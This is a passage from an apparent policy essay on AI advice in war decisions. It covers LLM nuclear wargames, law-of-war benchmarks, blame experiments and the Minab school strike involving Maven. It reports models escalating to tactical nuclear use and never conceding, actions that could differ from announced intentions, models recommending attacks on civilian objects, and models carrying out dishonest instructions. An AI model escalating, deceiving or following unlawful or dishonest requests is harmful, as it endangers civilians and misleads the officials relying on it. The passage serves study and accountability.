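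Longer simulations have produced more alarming behaviour. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival leaders in 21 nuclear crises. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. The available moves included eight concessions, ranging from a minor one to complete surrender, but no model ever chose one, even when it was losing.

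GPT-5.2 was usually restrained in open-ended games and lost all four, but it escalated much further in games with a deadline and won six of eight. Payne accepts that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so time pressure may not explain the whole difference. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times after the simulation randomly escalated an already extreme move to represent an accident. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once.

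Simulations have produced mixed results on whether AI escalates conflicts. *Artificial Instinct*, a report from NSI, a national security institute at George Mason University, found that human players consistently escalated a simulated conflict over Taiwan while the AI played defensively. Jensen and colleagues cite an earlier US-China wargame in which language models could be more aggressive than national security experts. League and Dawson (2026) argue in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that nobody yet knows why AI players escalate. The cause could be the model, the rules of the game or the wording of the instructions, and a ministry would need to know which before it could correct the problem.

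### Tests of legal advice

An AI adviser may also recommend something illegal. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* ran 90 simulated crises with three older models, and all three chose to attack civilian objects. Llama 3.1 averaged 3.47 such strikes per simulation, and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90. The models also tolerated more harm to civilians as the crises went on.

Newer models do better on a different test. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models 136 battlefield problems based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names of countries removed. Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the law of war in 92.0% of the decisions that tested it, GPT-5.4 Pro in 88.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 85.0%. Three small models that could run on a laptop complied in only 31.0% to 38.5%, and compressing them to save memory made them much worse. *ARMOR 2025* (2026), which asked 21 models 519 questions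 based on US military rules, also found large differences between them.

Models that complied with legal limits more often were also better at noticing which ones applied. Li and colleagues conclude that models violated limits mainly because they failed to notice them, rather than because they noticed and ignored them. An official could therefore help a model comply by naming the limits in the question, although the study didn't test this.

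How often a model refused to answer was a poor guide to its legal judgment. GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18.4% of the problems and Claude Opus 4.6 refused 8.1%, yet Claude complied with the law more often. The three commercial models refused problems linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused a problem about the former Soviet Union, even though the violence was similar. A government might therefore get a full set of options for one region and none for another, for reasons unrelated to the merits of using force.

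The scores in *WARBENCH* depend partly on who did the marking. Military lawyers wrote the criteria, but three of the language models being tested applied them. The problems were about how to fight a battle, and a model that correctly advises against bombing a hospital may still give bad advice about whether an attack is imminent enough to justify a war.

### What simulations can't show about cabinets

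In most of these simulations, the model played a leader or chose from a list, and no minister had to decide whether to accept its advice. A real minister can ask for more information, call an ally or wait. Jensen and colleagues left these options out of their lists so that the answers would be comparable, and they warn that their test doesn't imitate real use. A government's own system would also have its own instructions, documents and tools, which could make it behave quite differently from the public model it was built on.

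There is no agreed standard of correct advice either. Jensen and colleagues did not ask human experts the same questions, so their results can't show whether the models' advice is more warlike than that of a minister's existing advisers. Payne also thinks simulations need calibrating against known patterns of human reasoning. The models change quickly too, and both studies used versions that developers have since replaced.

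The experiments on people measure how they respond to advice about aircraft or quiz questions, and the simulations measure what models recommend about war. The largest gap is that neither shows how a group of ministers would respond to slanted advice about war when they also have party rivals in the room, voters to face and intelligence from other sources. The ministers might notice the slant and discount it, or each might assume that someone else had checked the advice.

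### What an alarm really means

Some of the knowledge that a minister needs is simple arithmetic. The earlier illustration assumed that 2% of large troop movements near a border precede an invasion. Suppose that for movements like the one in the invented case the figure is 5%, perhaps because relations with the neighbour are tense. The rest are exercises, and the system still flags 90% of invasions and 10% of exercises. Out of 1,000 such movements, the results would be:

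| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invasions | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Exercises | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| All movements | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Of the 140 flagged movements, 45 are invasions, or about 32%. The same calculation in probabilities is (0.90 × 0.05) ÷ (0.90 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95) = 0.32. A minister who ordered a strike after every flag would attack soldiers on exercise about two times in three.

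The flag is still useful, because it raises the estimated chance of an invasion from 5% to 32%. That is a good reason to send a reconnaissance flight, put forces on alert and telephone the neighbour's defence minister, but a very weak reason to start a war.

A responsible minister would first ask where the 5% came from, because what a flag means depends heavily on it. A flag would be right about 8% of the time if only 1% of comparable movements were invasions, and about 69% of the time if 20% were. Somebody has to decide which past movements are comparable, and two honest analysts may disagree, so the minister should hear from both.

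The 10% also needs checking because it is an average over all kinds of exercises. If the system flags 30% of very large exercises and this movement might be one of them, the chance of an invasion falls to about 14%. The minister should therefore ask whether the system takes account of the neighbour's announcements and whether anyone has tested it on exercises like this one, because without such tests the 10% is a guess.

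Other evidence of an invasion also matters. Suppose a second source is just as accurate and its errors are unrelated to the first source's. It would also flag about 40.5 of the 45 invasions but only 9.5 of the 95 exercises, so when both sources flag an invasion, they would be right 81% of the time. If the two sources share a model and its errors, like the three agencies described earlier, the figure may stay at 32%, so the minister needs to know what each report is based on.

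If a language model wrote the note, an aide can check it in a few minutes by asking the same question several times, with and without mentioning national survival. If the recommendation keeps changing, the minister should not rely on it. The aide should also ask the analysts whether any of them disagrees and which options they would add.

A minister with time for only one question should ask how many of the system's past alarms were followed by an invasion. The answer already accounts for how rare invasions are and how often the system is wrong. A new system may have no past alarms to count, and the minister should then treat its alarm as a reason to look for other evidence before ordering a strike.

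## Whom do people blame, and does blame change conduct?

People who argue over who is responsible for a mistaken strike all assume that assigning responsibility does some good, for example by making officials more careful. Whether it does depends on how people assign blame and how officials behave when they expect to be blamed. Researchers have run experiments on both questions, but most concern drones, driving or small sums of money, and none of those described here involves a minister who started a war on a machine's advice.

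### Dividing the blame

Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, turned Sparrow's imagined bombing of surrendering soldiers into an experiment with 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany. In their story, a general sends an aircraft to attack a factory, but the pilot bombs the soldiers. Some participants read that the pilot was an experienced human, and others that it was an AI system "fully capable of taking its own decisions". Everyone rated how morally responsible the pilot and the general were on a scale from 1 to 7.

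Sparrow had expected people to balk at holding a machine morally responsible. They blamed the AI pilot less than the human one, but its average rating was still above the middle of the scale. They also blamed the general more for sending an AI than for sending a person, by a similar margin in all three countries. The average blame for the pilot and general together was about the same in both versions, as if some of the blame had shifted from the pilot to the general. However, a general who sent an AI still received less blame than a human pilot who dropped the bomb.

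These results fit a prediction John Danaher made in 2016. He argued that people want to punish somebody for a serious harm, so when nobody deserves punishment there will be a "retribution gap" between what they want and what justice allows. They may then blame an innocent person, and a guilty one may encourage them to blame the machine.

An AI pilot chooses its own target, unlike a decision-support system. *The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) reports three survey experiments, on a representative sample of the US public, that varied the machine's autonomy. The more autonomous the machine was, the less people blamed the drone operator for a mistake that killed civilians. But the officials who bought the system may matter more than the operator.

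People can also blame an AI system's developer. In one analysis in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), about 160 people rated a human, an AI system and its developer after a bad outcome. On average they blamed the developer most, though they thought removing the AI would have done the most to prevent the outcome. The ratings varied greatly between the two versions of the experiment, so this doesn't show that people always blame developers most.

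There is less evidence about organisations, and it is less encouraging for anyone who thinks the institution is responsible. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) reports an experiment using stories based on real AI failures. When a story included a moral violation, participants thought the AI had done more wrong, but did not think worse of the organisation, programmers or users behind it. In another experiment, people blamed a human, a group and an AI-driven robot to a similar degree. People therefore seem willing to blame an organisation for what it does in its own name, but may overlook its role when it acts through a machine.

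*Terminator-style robots more likely to be blamed for civilian deaths* (2024) describes research led by Rael Dawtry at the University of Essex, which found that people blamed a military robot more for identical deaths when it was described as more advanced. If a ministry praises its warning system's intelligence when buying it, people might blame the system more for a later false alarm, which could benefit the ministry.

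Even so, people sometimes blame a human who had no control. *Autonomous surgical robotic systems and the liability dilemma* collected 2,191 responses from 78 countries to stories about patients harmed in robotic surgery. Respondents blamed surgeons less as the robot did more, but some still blamed the surgeon when no human had any role in the decision. Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone would predict this, though respondents were not judging soldiers or ministers.

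### Following the machine and defying it

*Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) reports an experiment in which participants chose to act selfishly or generously after receiving advice from an AI, advice from a person or no advice. Other participants could then spend some of their own money to punish them. They punished selfish people who had received no advice more than those advised to be selfish, but less than those advised to be generous. They thought people who followed an AI's selfish advice were more responsible than those who followed a person's, but did not punish them more.

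If the public treated ministers the same way, a minister who followed a system's recommendation to strike would face milder consequences than one who ordered the same strike after the system had advised waiting. Officials would then have a reason to get a machine's recommendation on file before doing what they already wanted to do. But people may judge the invented minister differently from the selfish participants, because the minister made an honest mistake and the participants knew what they were doing.

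The experiment also doesn't cover an official who rejects a genuine alarm. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* describes a study of a slightly closer case. A drone pilot had to choose between launching a strike that might kill a child and cancelling it at the risk of a terrorist attack. People held a human pilot far more responsible for cancelling than for launching, but blamed artificial agents about equally for either choice. These findings lend some support to Amoroso and colleagues' worry that fear of blame discourages operators from overriding a machine, although neither study tested this directly.

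### How responsible the user feels

Adriana Salatino and her colleagues at Belgium's Royal Military Academy have studied how much responsibility military personnel feel when a machine helps them. In their pilot study, *Fire! Do Not Fire!* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2023), 31 cadets played drone operators watching a radar grid. In the difficult cases, five allies would die if the cadet left an enemy alone, while attacking carried a 10% to 50% risk of killing 10, 20 or 30 allies. Each cadet worked with three levels of help: basic visual aids, an added scale showing the risk to allies, and a system that recommended whether to attack.

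The cadets then rated their responsibility from −100 (none) to 100 (full). The average was 84 with the basic aids, 72 with the risk scale and 59 with the recommendation. The difference between the last two could be due to chance, but both were clearly below the first. Software may therefore weaken a person's sense of responsibility by processing the information, even when it makes no recommendation.

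The cadets' decisions changed much less than their feelings. They did not attack significantly more or less often, and they chose the option with the lowest expected losses slightly more often with the recommendation than with the risk scale. An indirect measure of their sense of control, their estimate of the time between an action and its effect, did not change. People who say they feel less responsible may still decide just as carefully.

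*The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) reports a later experiment with 36 cadets and officers. Their average rating of their own responsibility fell from 75 without AI to 69 with it. The average was 71 when they had four seconds to decide and 73 when they had fifteen. Both differences are small, and the participants still felt largely responsible.

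In *Split-Second Decisions*, another experiment with cadets and officers, the advice was sometimes obviously wrong. The AI made participants more likely to follow wrong and morally questionable recommendations, and time pressure did not increase this effect. Participants felt less responsible when they had AI help, but seemed to adjust when the AI made a mistake. That is reassuring only if people can see the mistake in time, and the invented minister learned of the false alarm after the strike.

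These experiments compared AI help with less help or none, so they can't show whether a human adviser would have the same effect. Leib and colleagues cite earlier work in which people shared responsibility equally with human and AI advisers. Orders from humans may also have a similar effect, according to Neuroscience News' *Obeying Orders Lowers Moral Responsibility Perception in the Brain*, which covers a brain-imaging study of 19 officer cadets and 24 civilians. Some of the effect could come from working in a hierarchy.

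### Setting a goal without giving an order

People may also delegate in a way that spares them from admitting what they want. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, a study published in *Nature*, asked people to roll a die in private and report the result. They earned one cent for each point they reported, so lying paid. In two of the experiments, with 597 and 801 participants, some people reported their own rolls and others instructed a machine to do it. The results of the two were almost the same:

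| How people reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | about 95% |
| Gave the machine an exact rule for each roll | about 75% |
| Chose the examples from which the machine learned | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

Köbis and colleagues explain that a dial or a set of examples lets people benefit from a lie without telling the machine to lie. A minister who would never ask analysts to invent an invasion might still ask for a system that "never misses one", without thinking much about the false alarms this goal produces. The comparison is imperfect, because a sensitive alarm isn't dishonest and the participants were playing for cents. But it is a reason for ministries to make officials state how many false alarms they will accept for each real warning.

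In a further experiment, 390 people wrote their instructions in ordinary language. They asked machines to cheat no more often than they asked other people to, but the machines complied more often. Many of the 975 people who received the instructions refused to cheat fully, even though they would have earned more by complying. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each carried out 98% of the fully dishonest requests, and Llama 3.3 carried out 79%. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting the die to the end of the instructions reduced the models' cheating more reliably than a general reminder about honesty did. Developers have since replaced these models, and newer ones may refuse more often. Still, a ministry that replaces staff with software could lose people who would have refused an improper request.

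### Expecting to explain a decision

Knowing that a decision is important doesn't necessarily make people check a machine's advice. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), a study of a civilian task, people with more at stake took longer to decide but tended to defer more to the AI when it was wrong.

Having to explain a decision can work better. In an experiment published in 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flight task with an imperfect automated aid. Students who had to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer mistakes in relying on the aid. Accounting for other things, such as response time, did not help in the same way. An earlier study of professional pilots found no clear benefit from telling them they would have to explain themselves, but pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more.

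Accountability can also make people defensive. A 1999 review by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock found that people think most self-critically if they learn before deciding that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. If they know the audience's views, they tend to move towards them. If they have already committed themselves, they look for reasons why they were right. A minister whose prime minister openly favours a strike may treat an alarm as support for one. The minister might question the alarm more carefully if a well-informed committee with no known preference was going to examine the decision.

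What the minister has to justify also matters. Process accountability requires an official to show that they decided well with the information they had or could have obtained, while outcome accountability requires them to show that things turned out well. In *Hour of Judgment*, Sluga asks which produces better judgment, and the evidence is mixed. Many laboratory studies favour process accountability. But in 2017 Welton Chang, Tetlock and colleagues reported that, in a ten-month forecasting tournament with more than 1,000 people, those accountable for outcomes became more accurate than those accountable for process. Process accountability was better at getting people to share what they knew.

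The forecasters could learn because they predicted many events and regularly found out whether they were right, but a minister may decide whether to start a war only once in a career. In the earlier example where 32% of flags were genuine, a minister who attacked after a single flag would be right about one time in three. An inquiry that considered only the outcome would then approve of a reckless decision. It might also condemn a minister who had checked everything and was unlucky. Process accountability therefore suits decisions to start a war better, while outcome accountability could work for the analysts and suppliers whose systems make frequent smaller predictions.

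Even under process accountability, officials can follow a procedure without thinking. A signature confirming that someone "reviewed" the alarm is little evidence that they considered it carefully. An inquiry would learn more by asking what the minister thought before seeing the alarm, which evidence the staff checked independently, and what would have changed the minister's mind.

Closer scrutiny could also make people reject good advice. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla suggest in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* that people who expect more scrutiny may pay more attention to an adviser's imperfections, even when it is highly accurate. Soldiers may distrust AI even without added scrutiny. Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) quotes a study in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel tended to distrust a replica targeting system, especially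 when civilians were likely to suffer. The experiments on accountability mostly tested students, volunteers and pilots, so their results may not apply to ministers or senior officials who use AI to decide on war.

### Public blame and deserved blame

Public blame depends partly on who had control, as deserved blame should. It is reasonable to blame a general more for sending an AI pilot whose behaviour he couldn't predict, and an operator less if the machine made the choice. But a more impressive description of the robot shouldn't change the verdict. People also have selfish reasons to blame a machine. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* calls machines a convenient target because they don't suffer the consequences of blame that a person would.

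Blame is harder to assign in real cases than in experiments because the public doesn't know the facts. Kneer and Christen told their participants who flew the aircraft and what the general had ordered. After a real strike, people may know only that civilians died and that the armed forces use AI. Their anger is a good reason to hold an inquiry, which is still needed to establish who was responsible. In 2026 a mistaken US strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, killed at least 175 people, most of them schoolgirls. The strike came days after Anthropic's public quarrel with the Pentagon, and people began to speculate that Claude was partly to blame. An article in Lawfare argued that the real problem was the Pentagon's flawed process for choosing targets, whether or not AI was part of it.

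## The Minab school strike and the attempt to say who was responsible

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit a girls' primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. Outdated records, an AI system and the people who approved the target may all have contributed, so the five views of responsibility can be tested against a real case. The strike involved choosing a target in a war that had already begun, so it bears only indirectly on decisions to start one. But as in the invented case, people acted on a description of the world that others had prepared and that was wrong.

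### What happened in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood next to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. According to Amnesty International (2026), US officials said that air strikes across Iran began at 9.45 that morning, and the provincial governor said that the attack on the school came an hour later. It was a Saturday, a school day in Iran, and about 260 pupils were present, according to Marta Bo's legal analysis for the Asser Institute, *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that a satellite image from about 15 minutes before the attack shows the building undamaged.

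The UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran reported on the strike in September. It found seven points of detonation across the school and the base, according to *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (YAC News, 2026), an article on an activist site that quotes the report at length. One missile struck the lower floor of the school, and shortly afterwards another struck the upper floor, where children had moved. Weapons specialists identified the munition as a Tomahawk, a US cruise missile that Iran is not known to have. The mission concluded that the school building was "the intended point of impact", which rules out a missile aimed at the base that missed.

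Early reports put the number of dead at 175 or more, while the mission counted at least 156. About 120 of the dead were children, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026). O'Connor (2026) still used these figures in late November in the Newsweek article *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. The figures may not be final. The mission's chair, Sara Hossain, told the UN Human Rights Council that her investigators could not enter Iran and that their findings captured only part of what had happened, according to UN Geneva's *HRC 63- Human Rights in Iran* (2026). The investigators interviewed 73 witnesses, but their report also covered the Iranian government's killing of protesters, so only some of those interviews can have concerned Minab.

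President Trump first blamed Iran for the attack and later suggested that Iran had Tomahawks, according to *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026). On 11 March, *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026) described an early Pentagon finding that a US "targeting error" caused the attack, and unnamed officials have since confirmed American involvement to several news organisations. The US military has not officially acknowledged responsibility, according to *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (The Yeshiva World, 2026). However, the physical evidence that the missiles were American is strong.

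### A school that the database listed as a naval building

It is less certain why the US military aimed at a school, because most of the explanation comes from leaks and unnamed officials.

The building had been part of the base more than a decade earlier. By 2016 it was a separate school behind its own wall, according to Bo's analysis, and recent satellite images showed painted walls, play areas and sports fields. The Los Angeles Times, as summarised by The Decoder, found that an analyst noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not connected to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several more times, but nobody updated the database. The New York Times reported that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old.

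If these dates are right, old images can't be the whole explanation. Images from about 2019 should have shown a building that had been walled off from the base for roughly three years, and one analyst did notice the change that year. The military had the information it needed to correct the entry, but nobody did.

In July, 25 Democratic senators repeated this account in a letter to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, and the head of US Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). They also mentioned a more damaging press allegation that the system had contained warnings about the age of the intelligence and that people had ignored them for "expediency". Whether this is true matters a lot for blame. The people who approved the target may never have seen a reason to doubt it if the only warning was the 2019 note, but if the system showed them that the intelligence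 was old, they went ahead despite having a reason for doubt.

### Maven's part in the strike

The Maven Smart System, which Palantir runs for the Pentagon, was central to the air campaign. Senior US officials said the military relied on it to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

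According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the system's computer-vision models find possible targets in live video from satellites or drones and put a yellow box around each one. The user can select a target, compare the available aircraft or weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, then order the attack and watch its effects without switching to another system.

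Accounts differ on whether Maven proposed the school as a target. In March, Bo relied on New York Times reporting that the attack had not necessarily involved Maven's Claude-powered tools, and she considered human error the key factor. According to Air Force Times, former military officials told Semafor that "Humans — not AI — are to blame", and pointed to stale data that people had curated and fed to Maven. But in September, IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) reported that a Pentagon review had named reliance on Maven as a contributing cause, along with outdated intelligence and cuts to the staff who work to prevent civilian harm. The article's headline overstates these findings. In October, EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site.

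Both accounts could be true. Maven could have recommended the school because people had left it in the database as a naval building. The former officials would then be right that people made the original mistake, and Bloomberg would be right that the software passed it on. EconoTimes quoted David Petraeus, a retired US general, who said he believed a human had made the final decision. His belief is compatible with both accounts, but it is not a finding.

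Software can make an old mistake more dangerous even if it didn't cause it, because a target on a digital map may look equally certain whether somebody confirmed it that morning or ten years ago. Bo notes that such platforms have functions that flag old data and prompt users to check further. Perhaps nobody set these up properly, or the warnings appeared and people dismissed them, as the senators had read. Or staff may have assumed that Maven would catch stale data and so not looked for it themselves. Different people would be at fault in each case, and investigators would need the system's logs to find out which happened.

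Those logs may not exist, or may not record enough. When Airwars (2026) and The Independent investigated the 2024 strike in Iraq that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a US military spokesperson told them that the military has "no way of knowing" whether it used AI in specific airstrikes. The Pentagon's investigators may have reconstructed more about Minab, since they reportedly reached a conclusion about Maven.

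### When a mistaken strike is a war crime

The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. UN inquiries often use this standard, which is much easier to meet than proof beyond reasonable doubt. The finding is a good reason to open a criminal investigation, but it doesn't establish any individual's guilt.

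The mission found that the attackers meant to hit the building, but it did not find that they knew children were inside. Some coverage said that the United States had intentionally targeted a school, which is easy to misread as saying that it knew children were there. According to Anzalone, the mission thought the failure to identify the school went "beyond mere negligence" and that the United States had acted recklessly.

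Even a precision missile attack on a single building can be legally indiscriminate if the attacker has not properly directed it at a military objective. A defence lawyer would answer that the attackers did direct this one at what they took to be a naval building. The mission's finding that the strike was indiscriminate therefore depends heavily on recklessness, meaning that the attackers knowingly took an unjustified risk of being wrong. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thought the mission could have said more to make its case convincing.

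Bo had reached a similar conclusion in March. She explains that failing to take feasible precautions, such as verifying a target, is not itself a war crime, but a gross failure can be evidence that the attackers intended to hit civilians, knew they would, or accepted the risk. She argues that the failure at Minab was so apparent and the result so foreseeable that the people who chose the target would struggle to deny that they at least consciously accepted the risk.

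Bo's inference is strong if those people saw a warning that the intelligence was old. It is weaker if they trusted a database that gave no sign of a problem, because a person can be careless without being aware of a particular risk. A prosecutor would have to show what each of them saw, and the public evidence doesn't establish that.

An official could also be guilty under the mission's legal standard but not under the Rome Statute's. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted in its 2003 judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić that recklessness is enough for the crime of attacking civilians. The Rome Statute's general rule is stricter and requires intent and knowledge. The International Criminal Court is unlikely to decide the matter, since neither the United States nor Iran is a member.

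If AI was involved, Bo would also look for fault in decisions made well before the day of the strike. Military planners can choose which datasets a platform like Maven uses for its recommendations. If they let it rely on old maps, or failed to set it to prompt for newer images, she considers that a violation of the duty to take precautions, separate from anything the person who approved the strike did later. She warns that opaque software, on top of official secrecy, could make all of this harder to investigate.

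### The unpublished inquiry

The military opened its investigation in March and interviewed service members who had taken part in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Central Command cited the investigation when it declined to tell journalists whether AI had played a role. Arab News' *UN demands 'justice' after Iran school strike* (2026) reported that the UN's human rights chief urged Washington on 27 March to finish the investigation. Human Rights Watch (2026) called on the United States to investigate the attack as a war crime.

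Accounts of the investigation are hard to reconcile. According to press reports cited in the senators' letter, investigators submitted their findings in April, but KABC's *Pentagon Nears Completion of Investigation Into Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026) described the inquiry on 19 June as being in its final stages. In July, CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) cited three unnamed sources who said the investigation had sat with a military command for months while leaders held off ordering a standard review of the intelligence. Without that review, the inquiry would have had trouble explaining the most important fact in the case, that the database still listed a school as a military site.

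The senators wrote on 13 July and gave Hegseth and Cooper a week to act. They wanted the complete investigation without redactions, an unclassified version for the public, a plan to prevent similar mistakes and a briefing. O'Connor reported that by 26 November, nearly nine months after the strike, the Pentagon had still not released its findings. Outside lawyers, such as Amann and Dannenbaum (2026) in *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School*, have had to assess the strike from the evidence available to them.

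The Pentagon has a legitimate reason for some secrecy. A full report would probably describe how US forces choose targets, and those forces are still fighting Iran. This justifies removing details about methods and sources, but it doesn't explain why the public has received no summary. It also doesn't explain the reported delay in reviewing the intelligence, since the Pentagon could have done that review in secret.

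The Yeshiva World reports that Central Command has tightened its targeting process and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. This could help because software can compare thousands of listed targets with recent images, a check that nobody seems to have done properly for the school. But if the strike happened because staff left too much checking to Maven, more software could encourage them to do it again. Outsiders can't judge whether the changes address the cause while the findings about it are secret.

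### What each view explains and misses

The best evidence for holding the official responsible is that the people who approved the strike could have refused, and a recent satellite image would have shown them a school. Feldstein, a former US official whom O'Connor interviewed, says that operators have very little time to review each target, but this excuse is weaker for the first day of a war that the administration had spent weeks planning. The site was also a fixed building, so officials did not have to strike it within minutes, as they might a moving vehicle. They deserve much of the blame if they dismissed warnings that the intelligence was old. But if they saw no warnings, blaming them could make them what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a record that other people had left uncorrected for years.

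The institutional view explains more of what has been reported. An analyst who spotted the school could not connect the intelligence tool to the target database, and a junior officer could not restore the civilian-harm staff. The military also already had the correct information, because one of its own analysts had written it down. Whether a person or Maven picked the building makes little difference to the United States' responsibility as a state, because its armed forces carried out the attack either way. The UN mission urged the United States to compensate the victims in full. But calling the strike an institutional failure leaves out the people who reviewed the site and didn't change the entry, and those who may have ignored warnings.

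Palantir can answer that the military was responsible for the underlying data. That is a good defence against blame for the original error, and the former officials' account supports it, but it would not excuse a display that hid the age of the data or a warning function that failed to work as promised. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries seldom ask for tools to prevent civilian harm and so don't get them. This mainly criticises the buyers, although a company that knows its software will help select thousands of targets could suggest such tools itself. The case against Anthropic is weaker, because a report that Maven recommended the site doesn't show that Claude did.

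Minab is a poor example of a responsibility gap, because the mistake did not depend on a machine that had learned to do something nobody could foresee. A clerk with an old paper map could have made it. In 1999, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after the CIA misidentified the building and databases did not show that the embassy had moved there. Within a year the CIA had dismissed one officer and reprimanded several others, and the United States had agreed to pay compensation. The case suggests investigators can attribute this kind of error to particular people if the government lets them. There could still be a gap at Minab for whoever gave the final approval, if that person had checked everything available and found nothing wrong. There is also a public accountability gap, in Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's sense, because the victims' families still have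 no official explanation.

The view that many people share responsibility fits the reported chain of failures best. Most of the failures were ordinary, and different people could have prevented each one:

| Reported failure | Who might have prevented it |
|---|---|
| The 2019 note stayed outside the target database | The analyst, and those who ran the two systems |
| Later reviews left the entry unchanged | The reviewers and their supervisors |
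| People ignored warnings that the intelligence was old | Those who prepared and approved the target |
| Maven recommended the site | Those who configured Maven, and perhaps Palantir |
| The military had fewer civilian-harm staff | The leaders who made or approved the cuts |

If correcting the database at any one review would have prevented the strike, each reviewer's failure scores 1 on Chockler and Halpern's measure. The staff cuts are harder to assess, because more staff might have found the school or might have trusted the same database. The table also doesn't show how much each person knew, which separates a reckless officer from an analyst who reported the problem in the only tool available. This view therefore depends more than the others on the unpublished inquiry. The claim that many people were responsible is probably true, but without the inquiry it doesn't identify anyone who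 has to answer for the strike.

Lewis told O'Connor that whether anyone checks the result afterwards matters more than whether a human or a machine decides. In his experience, civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that only copies existing procedures can make such errors happen faster. His point suggests that officials who fail to investigate one strike are partly responsible if the same mistake causes another, though it doesn't settle who was to blame for the first mistake.

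### Did counting targets shape the war?

The White House counted more than 13,000 US targets in the first 38 days of the war, according to the Arms Control Association. In July, Cooper reportedly told the Pentagon and the White House that the list of targets in Iran "had been mostly exhausted". Yet when O'Connor wrote in November, Iran was still attacking US forces in the region, and few oil tankers were passing through the Strait of Hormuz.

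Steven Feldstein, a former deputy assistant secretary of state now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that armed forces use these systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible. The systems don't address whether hitting more targets, faster, leads to victory. He thinks leaders confused speed and scale with military success and were surprised when the war didn't go as they expected.

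If he is right, the software helped shape the war's strategy as well as its individual strikes. A commander who can see how many targets remain and how soon a missile could reach each of them has a precise measure of progress. It is harder to measure whether the bombing is making Iran's government more willing to negotiate, and nothing on the screen will prompt anyone to ask. Leaders could therefore spend their meetings on target counts instead.

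But American leaders focused on targets long before AI. O'Connor compares Cooper's remark to those of General Curtis LeMay during the Korean War and Donald Rumsfeld, then defence secretary, during the war in Afghanistan. In Vietnam, US commanders measured success by the number of enemy dead. Maven may have strengthened this old habit by supplying targets faster than human analysts could. Feldstein also offers an interpretation, without evidence from inside the government. A war can go badly for many reasons, so disappointing results don't prove that target counts misled anyone.

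Records of the leaders' meetings would be better evidence. If their briefings reported targets destroyed but seldom mentioned the aims of the war, Feldstein's explanation would look much stronger. If advisers warned that the bombing was not achieving those aims and leaders continued it, they could not easily blame the software. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems largely did what they were programmed to do. The president and his advisers were responsible for choosing the war's aims and checking whether the strikes served them.

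Feldstein's argument concerns how leaders conducted the war after it started. AI could also have affected the decision to start it, because leaders who believe that AI can help destroy 1,000 targets in a day may expect a quick victory and be more willing to attack. No public evidence shows that Trump reasoned this way. If he did, AI could have influenced his decision without producing any forecast or recommendation about whether to fight.

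## What legislatures, courts and inspectors can see today

Voters can't obtain the Minab findings or the minutes of meetings about the Iran war. They rely on legislators, inspectors general and judges to demand such records, and on government lawyers to review decisions before anyone carries them out. Secrecy was already an obstacle for all of them, and AI decision-support systems add a second. Most existing rules cover weapons or single operations rather than the software that informs a decision.

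### How the two black boxes combine

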